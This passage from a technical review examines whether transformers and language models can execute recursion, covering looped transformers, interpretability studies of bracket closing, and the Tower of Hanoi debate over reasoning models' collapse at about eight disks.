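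A method called PENCIL removes those details. When a call finishes, an ordinary program deletes the intermediate steps for that call from the model's context and leaves only the result. Calls that are still waiting stay in the context. For `fib(20)`, the context would have to hold at most 20 open calls and a few results, instead of a trace of more than 30,000 lines.

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used PENCIL to train a ten-layer transformer from scratch to run programs in MicroPy, a small language with function calls, recursion, conditions and changeable values. The training programs were random, and their traces had at most 128 lines. The human-written test programs copied, flipped, added and multiplied binary numbers, and checked and solved logic puzzles. Their traces had up to 7,552 lines. The network got every token right in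 all 252 runs, a total of about 225,000 steps.

Because the researchers trained a new network, this result shows what a transformer can learn, but not what existing code models have learned. The network's inputs were also never unusually long, since no step in the multiplication programs took more than 2,197 tokens and training allowed 4,096. Part of the training data was designed to cover rare arrangements of waiting calls, so the test programs mostly required more of the steps the network was trained on.

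A long trace also doesn't require deep recursion. If the last thing a MicroPy function does is call another function, the new call replaces the old one on the stack. Xu and colleagues report the number of trace lines but not of open calls. Still, their network had to do more itself than the networks that Yang and colleagues trained on one call at a time, because its input contained the waiting calls and it had to find each variable's value in the most recent one.

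It is hard to say how much of the success came from erasing finished work, because Xu and colleagues didn't train a second network on complete transcripts for comparison. They did calculate that complete transcripts could exceed the 4,096-token window before a program finished.

### Solving the innermost parts first

He used a similar idea for nested expressions, with two small transformers and a program that runs them repeatedly. One network finds the parts that are ready to solve, and the other replaces each of them with its value and copies the rest. The expressions put each operator after the values it applies to, with `+` for "or", `*` for "and" and `-` for "not":

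| | Expression |
|---|---|
| Start | `10+0-*1*` |
| After round 1 | `11*1*` |
| After round 2 | `11*` |
| After round 3 | `1` |

He trained the networks on expressions up to depth 5. At depth 12, this method got 66.7% of true-or-false expressions right, compared with 51.8% for a transformer that answered in one go. Guessing would get 50%, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. If runs that went wrong still ended on the right answer half the time, only about a third of the runs were correct throughout.

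MicroPy's perfect scores may be partly due to its network having less to copy. He's second network has to reproduce the unsolved parts of the expression in every round, and any copying error changes the problem it still has to solve. PENCIL leaves the unfinished text untouched. But Xu and colleagues also used a much larger network and far more training data, so copying may explain only part of the difference.

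Adding layers made no such difference. In He's comparison of ordinary transformers with between four and eight layers, accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point at any nesting depth. This doesn't prove that a shortage of layers was harmless, because none of the networks had trained on expressions deeper than 5, so training would not have taught a larger one to use its extra layers for depth 6.

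### Running the same layers more times

The model that needed extra passes to choose "glow sticks" was a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times. Adding passes at test time is probably the closest neural-network equivalent of raising Python's recursion limit.

The match is inexact because extra loops give the network more time to compute but don't enlarge the lists of numbers that hold its results. `count(5000)` needs room for 5,000 waiting calls as well as time to run them.

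In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues tested looped transformers on chains of facts. For example, finding "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" takes two steps, or hops, first from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The networks learned invented facts of this kind and had to answer without writing out any steps. In one comparison, all the networks trained on chains of up to 12 hops.

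Looped networks performed poorly on chains longer than those in training when they ran only as many loops as in training. With more loops and the same weights, a network trained with six loops reached 14 hops, and one trained with eight reached 19. By the working test, the network trained with eight loops had a rule that covered chains of 13 to 19 hops but had too few loops to apply it.

In a related experiment, extra loops helped only networks that had trained with more than four loops. This result is a useful control because it shows that extra loops don't improve every network.

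Running too many loops also caused errors. The network's preference for the right answer grew with each pass to a peak and then declined, a pattern Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline was enough for another answer to overtake the right one. A lack of loops can't explain these errors, since the network had run more than it needed.

### How far the gains go

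Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, used a task much like the one on which CWM lost its place. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour and swap balls in pairs, and the network has to say who ends up with which. It can't write anything down along the way. The networks trained on 2 to 10 swaps, and the looped ones ran once for every swap. These are the shares of tests in which all five answers were right:

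| Swaps | Looped, 1 layer | Looped, 4 wider layers | Ordinary, 12 wider layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–19 | 90.6% | 99.4% | 38.1% |
| 20–40 | 4.6% | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| 40–80 | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 0% |

The comparison between looped and ordinary networks shows what each design can learn. To test whether a trained network needed more loops, Jung and colleagues changed only the number of loops in a two-layer network. On 20 to 40 swaps, it got 20.0% right with one loop per swap, 29.4% with a quarter more loops, and 24.4% with three times as many. On 40 to 80 swaps, it never got more than 0.2% right with any number of loops they tried.

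Accuracy depended on position encoding and the number of tokens per swap, as well as on loops. The one-layer network scored 90.6% with one token per swap and no position encoding. With a standard absolute encoding, the score dropped to 18.0%. With the same encoding and several tokens per swap, it dropped to 0.3%. All three versions had been perfect on 2 to 10 swaps and ran the same number of loops. Tests of code could be affected in the same way, because even a simple command takes several tokens.

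Accuracy also depends on luck in training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that looped networks can contain computations that work far beyond the training length, but training doesn't reliably produce them. Jung and colleagues trained one six-layer design three times, and it got 29.4%, 17.8% and 10.8% right on problems with 20 to 40 swaps, so a single failed network is weak evidence about its design.

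### Nested expressions to depth 30

Chains of facts and swaps need only one running result, but in some expressions, certain parts can't be worked out until others are. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a looped network for such expressions. On each pass, it counts brackets to find the most deeply nested parts, solves them all at once and leaves the rest unchanged. It stops when no brackets are left, so the number of loops depends on the expression. The version for true-or-false formulas has only 280 adjustable numbers.

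After training on expressions of depth 1 and 2, these networks got every test expression right from depth 3 to depth 30. They also did so for arithmetic in which only the last digit counts, and for lists with operations such as "maximum". Some of the expressions were more than 40,000 tokens long. Standard looped transformers did far worse after the same training:

| Network | True-or-false formulas, depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
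|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bracket counting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard looped, learned position encoding | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| Standard looped, rotary position encoding | 98% | 50% | 12% |

Guessing would score 50%. Ito and colleagues gave the standard networks the right number of loops for each expression, so a shortage of loops can't explain why the networks failed at depth 3. The networks had most likely learned a method that worked only for the two depths they were trained on.

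The successful network passes the working test more clearly than any other here, because the same weights handled 28 new depths with only more passes added. But its designers had built in much of the rule, including the decision to solve the deepest part first. The network had to learn in training which symbols open and close a bracket, which symbols to combine and what each operation gives. The expressions also need every bracket written out, whereas ordinary code often leaves the order of operations to convention, as in `2 + 3 * 4`.

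The network doesn't need a separate stack for an expression because the parts it hasn't solved yet stay in place in the input. But the three lines of `count` don't contain the 5,000 calls that `count(5000)` will make, so a network of this kind would need somewhere else to store them.

### Why extra loops stop helping

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) looked inside looped networks to find out why they fail on long chains. They again used chains of facts, and trained the networks on inputs of up to 12 tokens, one for the starting point and one for each hop. One type of network kept its current result at the token where it would give the answer. On each pass, it picked out the next relation, such as "spouse of", and updated the result.

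On inputs of 30 tokens, this network got only 5.5% of hops 12 to 19 right. The researchers then ran it on just the first 20 tokens of the same input and copied its internal result from that run into the same pass of the 30-token run. Accuracy on the next hop rose to 83.6%. Neither the weights nor the longer input had changed, so the network could still apply the relations, and its errors came mainly from the internal result it was applying them to.

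The copied result contained the correct current answer, so this is teacher forcing inside a network. In other tests, Liang and colleagues copied in a result from a different question, and the network applied its own next relation to that result, so it was computing the next answer rather than repeating one that came with the copy.

A network can also fail when it still has both the rule and the value, because the value is no longer in a form that the rule can use. In a second type of network, each result moved along the input from token to token. After a few extra passes, the researchers could still read the right result from the network's numbers 96.9% of the time, but the probability of the correct next step had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a fixed adjustment, the average difference between newly computed and older results, raised that probability to 0.70. The same adjustment worked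 for results at different positions, so it can't have supplied the answers.

This suggests why adding loops can help at first but eventually make results worse. Each pass takes the computation a step further, but it also changes results already computed. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that in the looped networks it analyses, the learned update that carries information further also sets the limit beyond which more passes do damage.

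A recovery on longer problems doesn't always mean that a network is following every step, either. One of the tasks that Liang and colleagues used repeatedly multiplies a number by a given value, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose the fixed number is 30 and the next two multipliers are 5 and 6. Starting from any number *s*, the result is

(5*s* + 1) × 6 + 1 = 30*s* + 7

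which always leaves a remainder of 7. Everything before those two steps has stopped mattering, so a network could ignore it and still be right, however long the chain was. On tasks where steps could lose information like this, Liang and colleagues found networks that gave correct answers to longer problems while many of the intermediate results were faint or missing. Swapping balls doesn't allow this shortcut, because every swap is reversible and any change to the starting arrangement changes the final one.

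## What happens inside a model that closes the wrong number of brackets?

A model can have the right rule but still fail because it gives more weight to something else, and extra loops or a shorter context can't fix that. To find such a case, researchers have to look at what each part of the model contributes to an answer. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) does this for one of the simplest programming tasks, closing the brackets at the end of a line.

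They tested seven language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. A typical prompt was:

```python
#print the string 454
print(str(str(454
```

The right continuation is `)))`. The prompts needed one to four closing brackets and otherwise differed only in the random number they contained. Each model has a single token for each of `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`, so it had to choose among the four immediately, without writing out any steps.

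| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Occasional errors can't explain accuracy falling from 100% to 1% with one more bracket. Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, since GPT-2 XL got every three-bracket prompt wrong and the much smaller GPT-2 Medium got 93% of them right.

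### Reading one part's vote

In each layer of a transformer, several attention heads run in parallel, each with its own weights, and a set of neurons processes each token separately. Each head and neuron adds a list of numbers to a running total for the token. After the last layer, the model uses the total to score every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is its most likely next token.

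Because the total is a sum, each token's score is also a sum of contributions, apart from a final rescaling. Researchers can therefore take the list that a single head added and score it by itself in the same way. This technique, known as the logit lens, shows roughly how much the head raises or lowers each token's score.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a prompt that needs three brackets:

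| | `)` | `))` | `)))` | `))))` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Head B | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything else | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Total with head A doubled | 5 | 11 | 12 | 6 |

The model outputs `))`, although head A adds more to the score of the right token, `)))`. Suppose a head adds *g* more to the right token's score than to its rival's, but the rival's total score is still higher by *m*. Multiplying the head's output by *α* corrects the answer if (*α* − 1)*g* > *m*. Here *g* is 2 and *m* is 1, so any multiplier above 1.5 is enough.

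A vote measures only a part's direct effect on the answer. Later layers also use a head's output, so the head may have indirect effects that its vote doesn't include.

### Many narrow parts and one good head

Rai and colleagues counted a part as accurate on a case, such as the three-bracket prompts, if it favoured the right token over the other three at least 70% of the time. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were accurate on one case, six on two and one on all four. That last head, head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0), was right almost 100% of the time on every case, while the full model averaged 96%.

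No other model had a head that was accurate on all four cases. GPT-2 XL had a head that was accurate on one, two and three brackets, even though the model as a whole got none of the three-bracket prompts right.

An attention head can be accurate on a single case without using the prompt. If it always promotes `))`, it gets every two-bracket prompt right. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, had already found a head like this, L27H24, in CodeLlama. L27H24 and another head, L30H0, both attend mostly to the innermost function call that is still open, but L30H0 promotes the number of brackets the line needs, while L27H24 always promotes two.

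L30H0 can't be the whole mechanism, though. If it takes most of its information from the name of the innermost open function, that information must already include the depth, so earlier layers must have computed it.

Neurons are more limited than heads. Each one always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by an amount that depends on the prompt, and a negative multiplier reverses which tokens it favours. For one neuron in CodeLlama, the multiplier averaged −1.04 on one-bracket prompts, favouring `)`, and 1.29 on four-bracket prompts, favouring `))))`. But a positive multiplier also favoured `)))`, which is wrong on four-bracket prompts. Rai and colleagues found that most heads and neurons were this unselective, and that almost none favoured a token only when it was correct.

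### Making ten heads count for more

If the accurate heads are being outweighed by the others, strengthening them should help. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by how many cases they were accurate on, and then by how reliably they favoured the right token. They then multiplied the output of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, a method they call RASteer.

Strengthening ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. Ten heads were also enough to bring GPT-2 Large and the three largest models to about 100% on four brackets. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every case, except that GPT-2 Small still failed on four brackets.

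This supports the third reading of a failure, in which a model has a mechanism that works but other parts outweigh it, as in the program that held both `count` and a faulty table. The prompts are so short that a lack of memory is an unlikely cause. Changing the balance between existing parts helped.

The same heads and multiplier had to work for all four cases. Accuracy on the one-bracket and two-bracket prompts stayed close to 100%. It would have fallen if strengthening the heads had simply favoured longer runs of brackets, so the heads must have responded differently to different depths.

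Results on arithmetic provide a control. Strengthening 30 heads raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition, so the method doesn't create an ability wherever one is missing. The control is rough, because a choice among four tokens is easier to correct than a sum with hundreds of possible answers.

General coding ability changed little in two of the three models that Rai and colleagues checked. On HumanEval's 164 problems, strengthening 20 heads took CodeLlama from 50 correct solutions to 49, Pythia from 17 to 18, and Llama 2 from 19 to 28. Better bracket-closing might explain Llama 2's gain, but only if bracket errors caused the original failures, which would need to be checked. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

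GPT-2 Small's failure on four brackets remains unexplained. It had only one head accurate on that case, but so did GPT-2 Medium, where the method worked. The heads in the two models were also about equally reliable. GPT-2 Small may lack something that the other models have, or the method may have strengthened the wrong heads.

The choice of heads to strengthen can matter a lot. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads gave about 100% accuracy on four brackets, but also strengthening five heads that do intermediate work on earlier tokens lowered it to 4%. In Pythia, by contrast, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to about 100%. Failing to restore accuracy by strengthening some heads is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a rule.

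### What might the heads be counting?

Rai and colleagues call a mechanism sound if its head or neuron is accurate on more than one case, which is a weak test for a recursive rule. In most of the models, the rescue shows that a group of heads can together distinguish four kinds of prompt, but a four-row table could do the same.

The prompts make it hard to tell what the heads respond to. Each extra level adds one `str` and one opening bracket, and makes the line longer. A head could get every prompt right by counting any of these, without keeping track of which brackets are still open. Other prompts would separate the possibilities:

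| Code so far | Right answer | Count every opening bracket | Subtract closing from opening brackets | Count `str` and add one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print(str(str(454` | `)))` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `print(str(abs(454` | `)))` | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| `print(str(7), str(454` | `))` | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| `print("(", str(454` | `))` | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| `print(str([454` | `]))` | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Intervening code, as in the third and fourth rows, tests whether the mechanism ignores brackets that are already closed or inside a string. Mixed bracket types, as in the last row, test whether it tracks the order of open brackets as well as their number, since a count of three doesn't determine which bracket to close first.

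Testing greater depths would show whether the mechanism extends beyond a short table. Miller, Rai and Yao partly tested this with prompts that had up to 12 opening brackets, some of them already closed. CodeLlama correctly completed every prompt that needed two or four closing brackets, but only 76% of those that needed three. All 20 failures were on prompts with 9 to 11 opening brackets, while the prompts that needed four closing brackets never had more than eight opening ones. The number of brackets left to close was evidently not the main difficulty.

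Miller, Rai and Yao averaged L30H0's contributions over each case, so their results don't show whether it promoted the correct answer on those 20 prompts. If it did while the full model was wrong, that would be much better evidence than anything at depth four that the model has the rule but other components override it. If L30H0 also promoted a wrong answer on those prompts, then the information it uses has a limit too.

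Another problem is that Rai and colleagues chose the heads using 350 prompts with known answers for each case, including the four-bracket case. In principle, this choice could have supplied the answers. Choosing 10 heads out of 1,200 can convey up to about 80 bits of information, while a table that matches four kinds of prompt to four tokens needs only 8. Testing on new prompts doesn't rule this out, because they had the same four forms with different numbers.

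A better test would be to choose the heads and the multiplier using only prompts that need one to three brackets, then test on prompts that need four. GPT-2 XL would be a good model to start with. If accuracy on four brackets still rose from 0% to about 100%, it would be hard to argue that the experimenters had supplied the rule.

### A Python model that averages its brackets

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give a much more complete account of how one model closes brackets. They trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, which leaves few enough connections for people to follow. One task was to decide whether a list should end with `]` or `]]`.

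To detect a nested list, the model first marks each `[`. An attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting.

An average depends on length as well as depth. In a simplified example, a ten-token flat list with one `[` averages 0.10 and a ten-token nested list with two averages 0.20, so any threshold between those values separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens and still has only two `[`, its average drops to 0.05 and it looks flat.

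The researchers used this account to predict two failures. A comment containing unmatched opening brackets made the model write `]]` after a flat list, and a very long nested list made it write a single `]`. The long list also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the problem isn't limited to models with few connections.

In the second failure, accuracy falls as the list gets longer, as it would with a shortage of attention. Sharpening attention wouldn't help, though, because the head gives every token nearly the same score, and multiplying equal scores by the same number leaves them equal. The model has a shortcut that works on short lists, and other heads don't appear to be outweighing a correct one.

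In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found something similar in small transformers trained to output the current nesting depth. All four attention heads in the first layer averaged over the earlier tokens in almost the same way, and none specialised in counting brackets. The neurons then computed the depth from the average. Jiang also counted brackets in 2,000 excerpts from real Python functions, and only 7 of the 16 possible depth values occurred. Such code would give a model few training examples of the deep nesting on which its method fails.

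### How many are open, and which kind?

With several kinds of bracket, a model has to track which kind is open as well as how many, and it can lose one without losing the other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a model that gave `>` a probability of 0.547 after `< u , v`. Removing two small components of the model's weights cut this to 0.046, and the model shifted towards other closing symbols. It apparently still had the information that something was open, but not that it was an angle bracket. Rai and colleagues' prompts can't detect this kind of failure because they use only round brackets.

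In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Dyck languages with 20 to 40 kinds of bracket, where each closing bracket must be the same kind as its opening partner. When a bracket was about to close, the second layer attended almost entirely to that partner. In the harder languages, blocking this attention link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point. In the simpler setting, the networks remained at least 99.4% accurate on such pairs in strings longer or deeper than those in training.

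The researchers could also read the nesting depth from the networks' numbers with a probe, a simple formula fitted for that purpose. When they removed the depth information the probe had found, the networks' accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that the networks represent depth but depend much more on finding the matching bracket.

Jiang's results are a reason to be careful with the first half of that conclusion. After Jiang removed the direction a probe had used to read the depth, a newly fitted probe could still read it perfectly, so the information was still there. Sharma and colleagues' own further tests also suggest that depth may help direct the attention. The result from blocking the link doesn't rely on a probe, so the problem Jiang found doesn't affect it.

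Attention patterns can mislead too. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined networks whose training strings fit two rules equally well. One rule checks for correct nesting, and the other only checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A string such as `())(` satisfies only the second. Networks with heads that tracked nesting were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Yet removing some of those heads made the networks follow that rule more closely, so the heads were a sign of the rule but not its cause. L30H0's attention to open function calls is likewise a clue that CodeLlama tracks nesting, but it doesn't prove that this is how the model gets its answers.

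The evidence of a stack is better in a larger model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) traces bracket completion to 26 of a language model's 144 attention heads and neuron layers. Some of them maintain a representation of a stack in which each slot contributes separately, recording whether it is full and which kind of bracket it holds. Removing this representation lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

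One would expect separate slots from a stack of limited size, not from a table with a row for every combination of brackets. Still, the model got well under two thirds of these closing brackets right even with its stack intact.

### An automaton that fails after 20 steps

All these models had to choose a bracket immediately. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of transformers that write out their intermediate steps. The main task resembled tracking swapped balls. Five items could be in any of 60 arrangements, and the transformer wrote down the new arrangement after every move.

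A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. With 60 arrangements and 60 possible moves, the rule here has to cover 3,600 combinations. The researchers found that neurons in the last layers did most of this work. For any two prompts, they calculated:

overlap = neurons active on both prompts / neurons active on at least one

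The overlap was close to 1 when two prompts led to the same arrangement and close to 0 when they led to different ones, even if the prompts looked alike. The network had therefore developed a distinct set of neurons for each state, as an automaton requires.

The network also used the states it wrote down as an automaton should, needing only the latest one to produce the next. Errors in older states therefore did almost no harm, but when the latest state was wrong, the next was right only 1.7% of the time.

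But the mechanism didn't carry over to longer sequences. A network trained on sequences of up to 20 moves got 99% of 20-move sequences completely right, 87% at 22 moves, 24% at 24 and none at 30. If its error rate per move had stayed constant, it would have got about 99% right at 24 moves. An LSTM trained on the same lengths got every sequence right at all of these lengths.

This problem differs from the one Rai and colleagues describe, in which models failed on short prompts while some heads favoured the right answer. In the longer sequences here, the neurons for the right state themselves became less reliably active after the 20th step. When a sequence was only slightly too long, they partly recovered over the last few steps, so the researchers suggested that the neurons may not be the main limit.

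The network may lose its place in the list of moves, as CWM did in long programs. At each step it has to find the latest state and the next move, and in a longer list only the search for the move has to reach a new position. An experimenter could test this by copying the internal representation of the correct move from a shorter run into the longer one. If this restored accuracy, the network would still have its rule for updating the arrangement but would be failing to find the right move.

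Even a perfect automaton of this kind wouldn't be evidence of recursion. Sixty states are enough to track five items through any number of moves, but each new level of nested brackets adds combinations that need their own states.

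## If a model can write a recursive program but cannot trace it, does it know the recursion?

A language model can often write a correct recursive program but then make mistakes when it traces that program. In *ReMind*, for example, OpenAI's o1 predicted every test output for only 64% of the competition programs it had written correctly. The best-known argument about this gap concerns the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

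The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first peg and the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. A short recursive function prints the solution:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0: return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print("disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
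    hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

To move *n* disks, the function moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, 8 disks take 255, and 15 disks take 32,767.

*Planning with Transformers* (2026) sets out a run for three disks as a list of instructions, of which a model would see only the next one at each step. The run begins like this:

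| Step | Instruction | What happens | Still waiting, next one first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move 3 disks from 1 to 3 | Splits into three | 2 disks from 1 to 2; disk 3 from 1 to 3; 2 disks from 2 to 3 |
| 2 | Move 2 disks from 1 to 2 | Splits into three | disk 1 from 1 to 3; disk 2 from 1 to 2; disk 1 from 3 to 2; disk 3 from 1 to 3; 2 disks from 2 to 3 |
| 3 | Move disk 1 from 1 to 3 | Disk moves | disk 2 from 1 to 2; disk 1 from 3 to 2; disk 3 from 1 to 3; 2 disks from 2 to 3 |
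| 4 | Move disk 2 from 1 to 2 | Disk moves | disk 1 from 3 to 2; disk 3 from 1 to 3; 2 disks from 2 to 3 |

With *n* disks, at most 2*n* − 1 instructions are ever waiting. Eight disks take 255 moves but leave no more than 15 instructions waiting at once, because the number of moves grows much faster than the number of waiting instructions. A failure at 8 disks may have more to do with trace length than with recursion.

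### The collapse at eight disks

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every move in 25 attempts at each size and accepted any legal solution, not just the shortest. Claude solved nearly all puzzles with 5 disks and almost none with 8 or more. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% with 8 disks, but its accuracy collapsed at 9.

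The researchers then put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This is good evidence that the models weren't failing because they didn't know the algorithm. It is weaker evidence about whether they can follow an algorithm given in a prompt, since they had very probably seen this one many times and learned nothing new from the prompt.

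To answer that objection, the researchers also supplied an algorithm for Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real improvement. But this algorithm was a search that tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still had to do most of the work of finding the solution. Supplying the winning strategy, as Pushkin and Abbé later did in their prompts, would have made a fairer comparison.

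With 8 disks, models typically made their first error around move 40 or 50 of 255. With 10 disks, the first error usually fell within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves, and with 12 disks Claude sometimes failed before move 50. Fifty moves take only about 500 tokens, so the move list was still far from filling the available space.

Claude's risk of a slip at each move was evidently higher in bigger puzzles, much as Ramezanali and colleagues found in their mazes. Independent slips at a constant rate don't fit these figures well. If half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 45, the slip rate would be about 1.5% per move, and Claude would have solved only about 62% of the 5-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them.

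The models' written working grew with the number of disks up to about the point of collapse and then shrank, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. This makes the failure hard to classify as either a missing rule or a lack of resources, because the models left an available resource unused.

### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the collapse came from requiring models to write out every move. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to solve the puzzle with 15 disks by writing a Lua function that prints the moves. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens.

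At about 10 tokens per move, a full list for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens, roughly five times the 64,000-token limit. The longest full list that fits is for 12 disks. So the objection is sound for 13 disks and above, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those sizes. But it can't explain a collapse at 8 disks, where the list takes about 2,600 tokens.

In a revised version, Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggested that the models choose to stop early. One model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may well happen with long lists. But stopping early would leave a list unfinished, which doesn't explain the wrong moves that the simulator found near the start.

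Lawsen's own test was very preliminary. He gives no exact success rates or number of trials, and explains in a footnote that the budget didn't allow enough trials for a strong statistical test. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later essay in which Lawsen describes the reply as "intended as obvious satire" and regrets how it turned out. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it for that reason.

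However seriously Lawsen meant the paper, one of its arguments was certainly right. In another of the Apple group's puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions. The researchers included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Those cases have no solution, but the researchers gave the models zero for failing to find one.

Writing a program for 15 disks is no harder than writing one for 3, because the function is the same. A model that had memorized the function from a textbook would pass at any number of disks, and more trials wouldn't have fixed this weakness in the test.

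### Stages, simulators and smaller puzzles

Asking for shorter answers did not prevent the failure, which is evidence against answer length as the cause. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages, with each prompt giving the current position and asking for a fixed number of further moves. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at 4 disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

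The researchers conclude that the difficulty comes from the structure of the puzzle rather than the length of the output. Their result doesn't quite show this, because mistakes still add up when the answer is split into stages. A model that got 99% of moves right would finish 255 moves without a mistake only 8% of the time, however short each stage was.

They also repeated the river puzzle using only solvable cases. Gemini solved even the case with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, and had the most trouble with 5 pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few routes work. The models Shojaee and colleagues tested had failed with just 3 pairs, which takes 11 moves. Gemini had little difficulty with that case, so the earlier failure may have been specific to those models.

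*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 on the Tower of Hanoi without requiring them to remember where the disks were. The models made one move at a time in a simulator that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The puzzles had at most 8 disks, and the 30,000-token limit never cut an answer short.

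The models' performance collapsed at fewer disks when they used the simulator than when they wrote the whole solution at once. With the simulator, the models kept returning to earlier positions and often repeated the same moves, although nearly every position has only three legal moves. Su and colleagues suggest that a model writing everything at once can rely on memorized solutions, which help less when it has to respond to one position at a time. The researchers ran each test only once and used only two families of models.

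Their simulator also kept every earlier move in the prompt, including the bad ones, so self-conditioning could explain some of the looping. When Pushkin and Abbé gave o4-mini only the current position and the winning strategy, its error rate on any single step was at most 8% in puzzles of up to 12 disks.

### Which claims survived

Su and colleagues largely reproduced the Apple group's main observation, that reasoning models of early 2025 collapsed at around 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi when they had to list the moves. Neither the token limit nor ignorance of the algorithm explains this collapse. The river-crossing puzzles that had no solution had to be dropped from the evidence. The Apple group's broader claim, that models have a fundamental limit on carrying out exact steps, looks doubtful because o4-mini rarely made mistakes on single moves.

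Lawsen was right, however, about the river puzzle and the largest towers. The models could probably write the program too, although the test was very small. But the inference that they collapsed at 8 disks only because they had to type out the moves doesn't hold.

Newer models still fail when a puzzle is large enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. They report that accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. They argue that the accuracy of a model that really follows an algorithm should decline gradually, so a sudden fall points to pattern matching.

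That inference is weak for this puzzle because each added disk doubles the number of moves. As with full binary expressions, a small, constant chance of error on each move would be enough to make accuracy fall steeply. Utsho and colleagues also define the point of collapse as the point where accuracy falls fastest, which exists on any declining curve.

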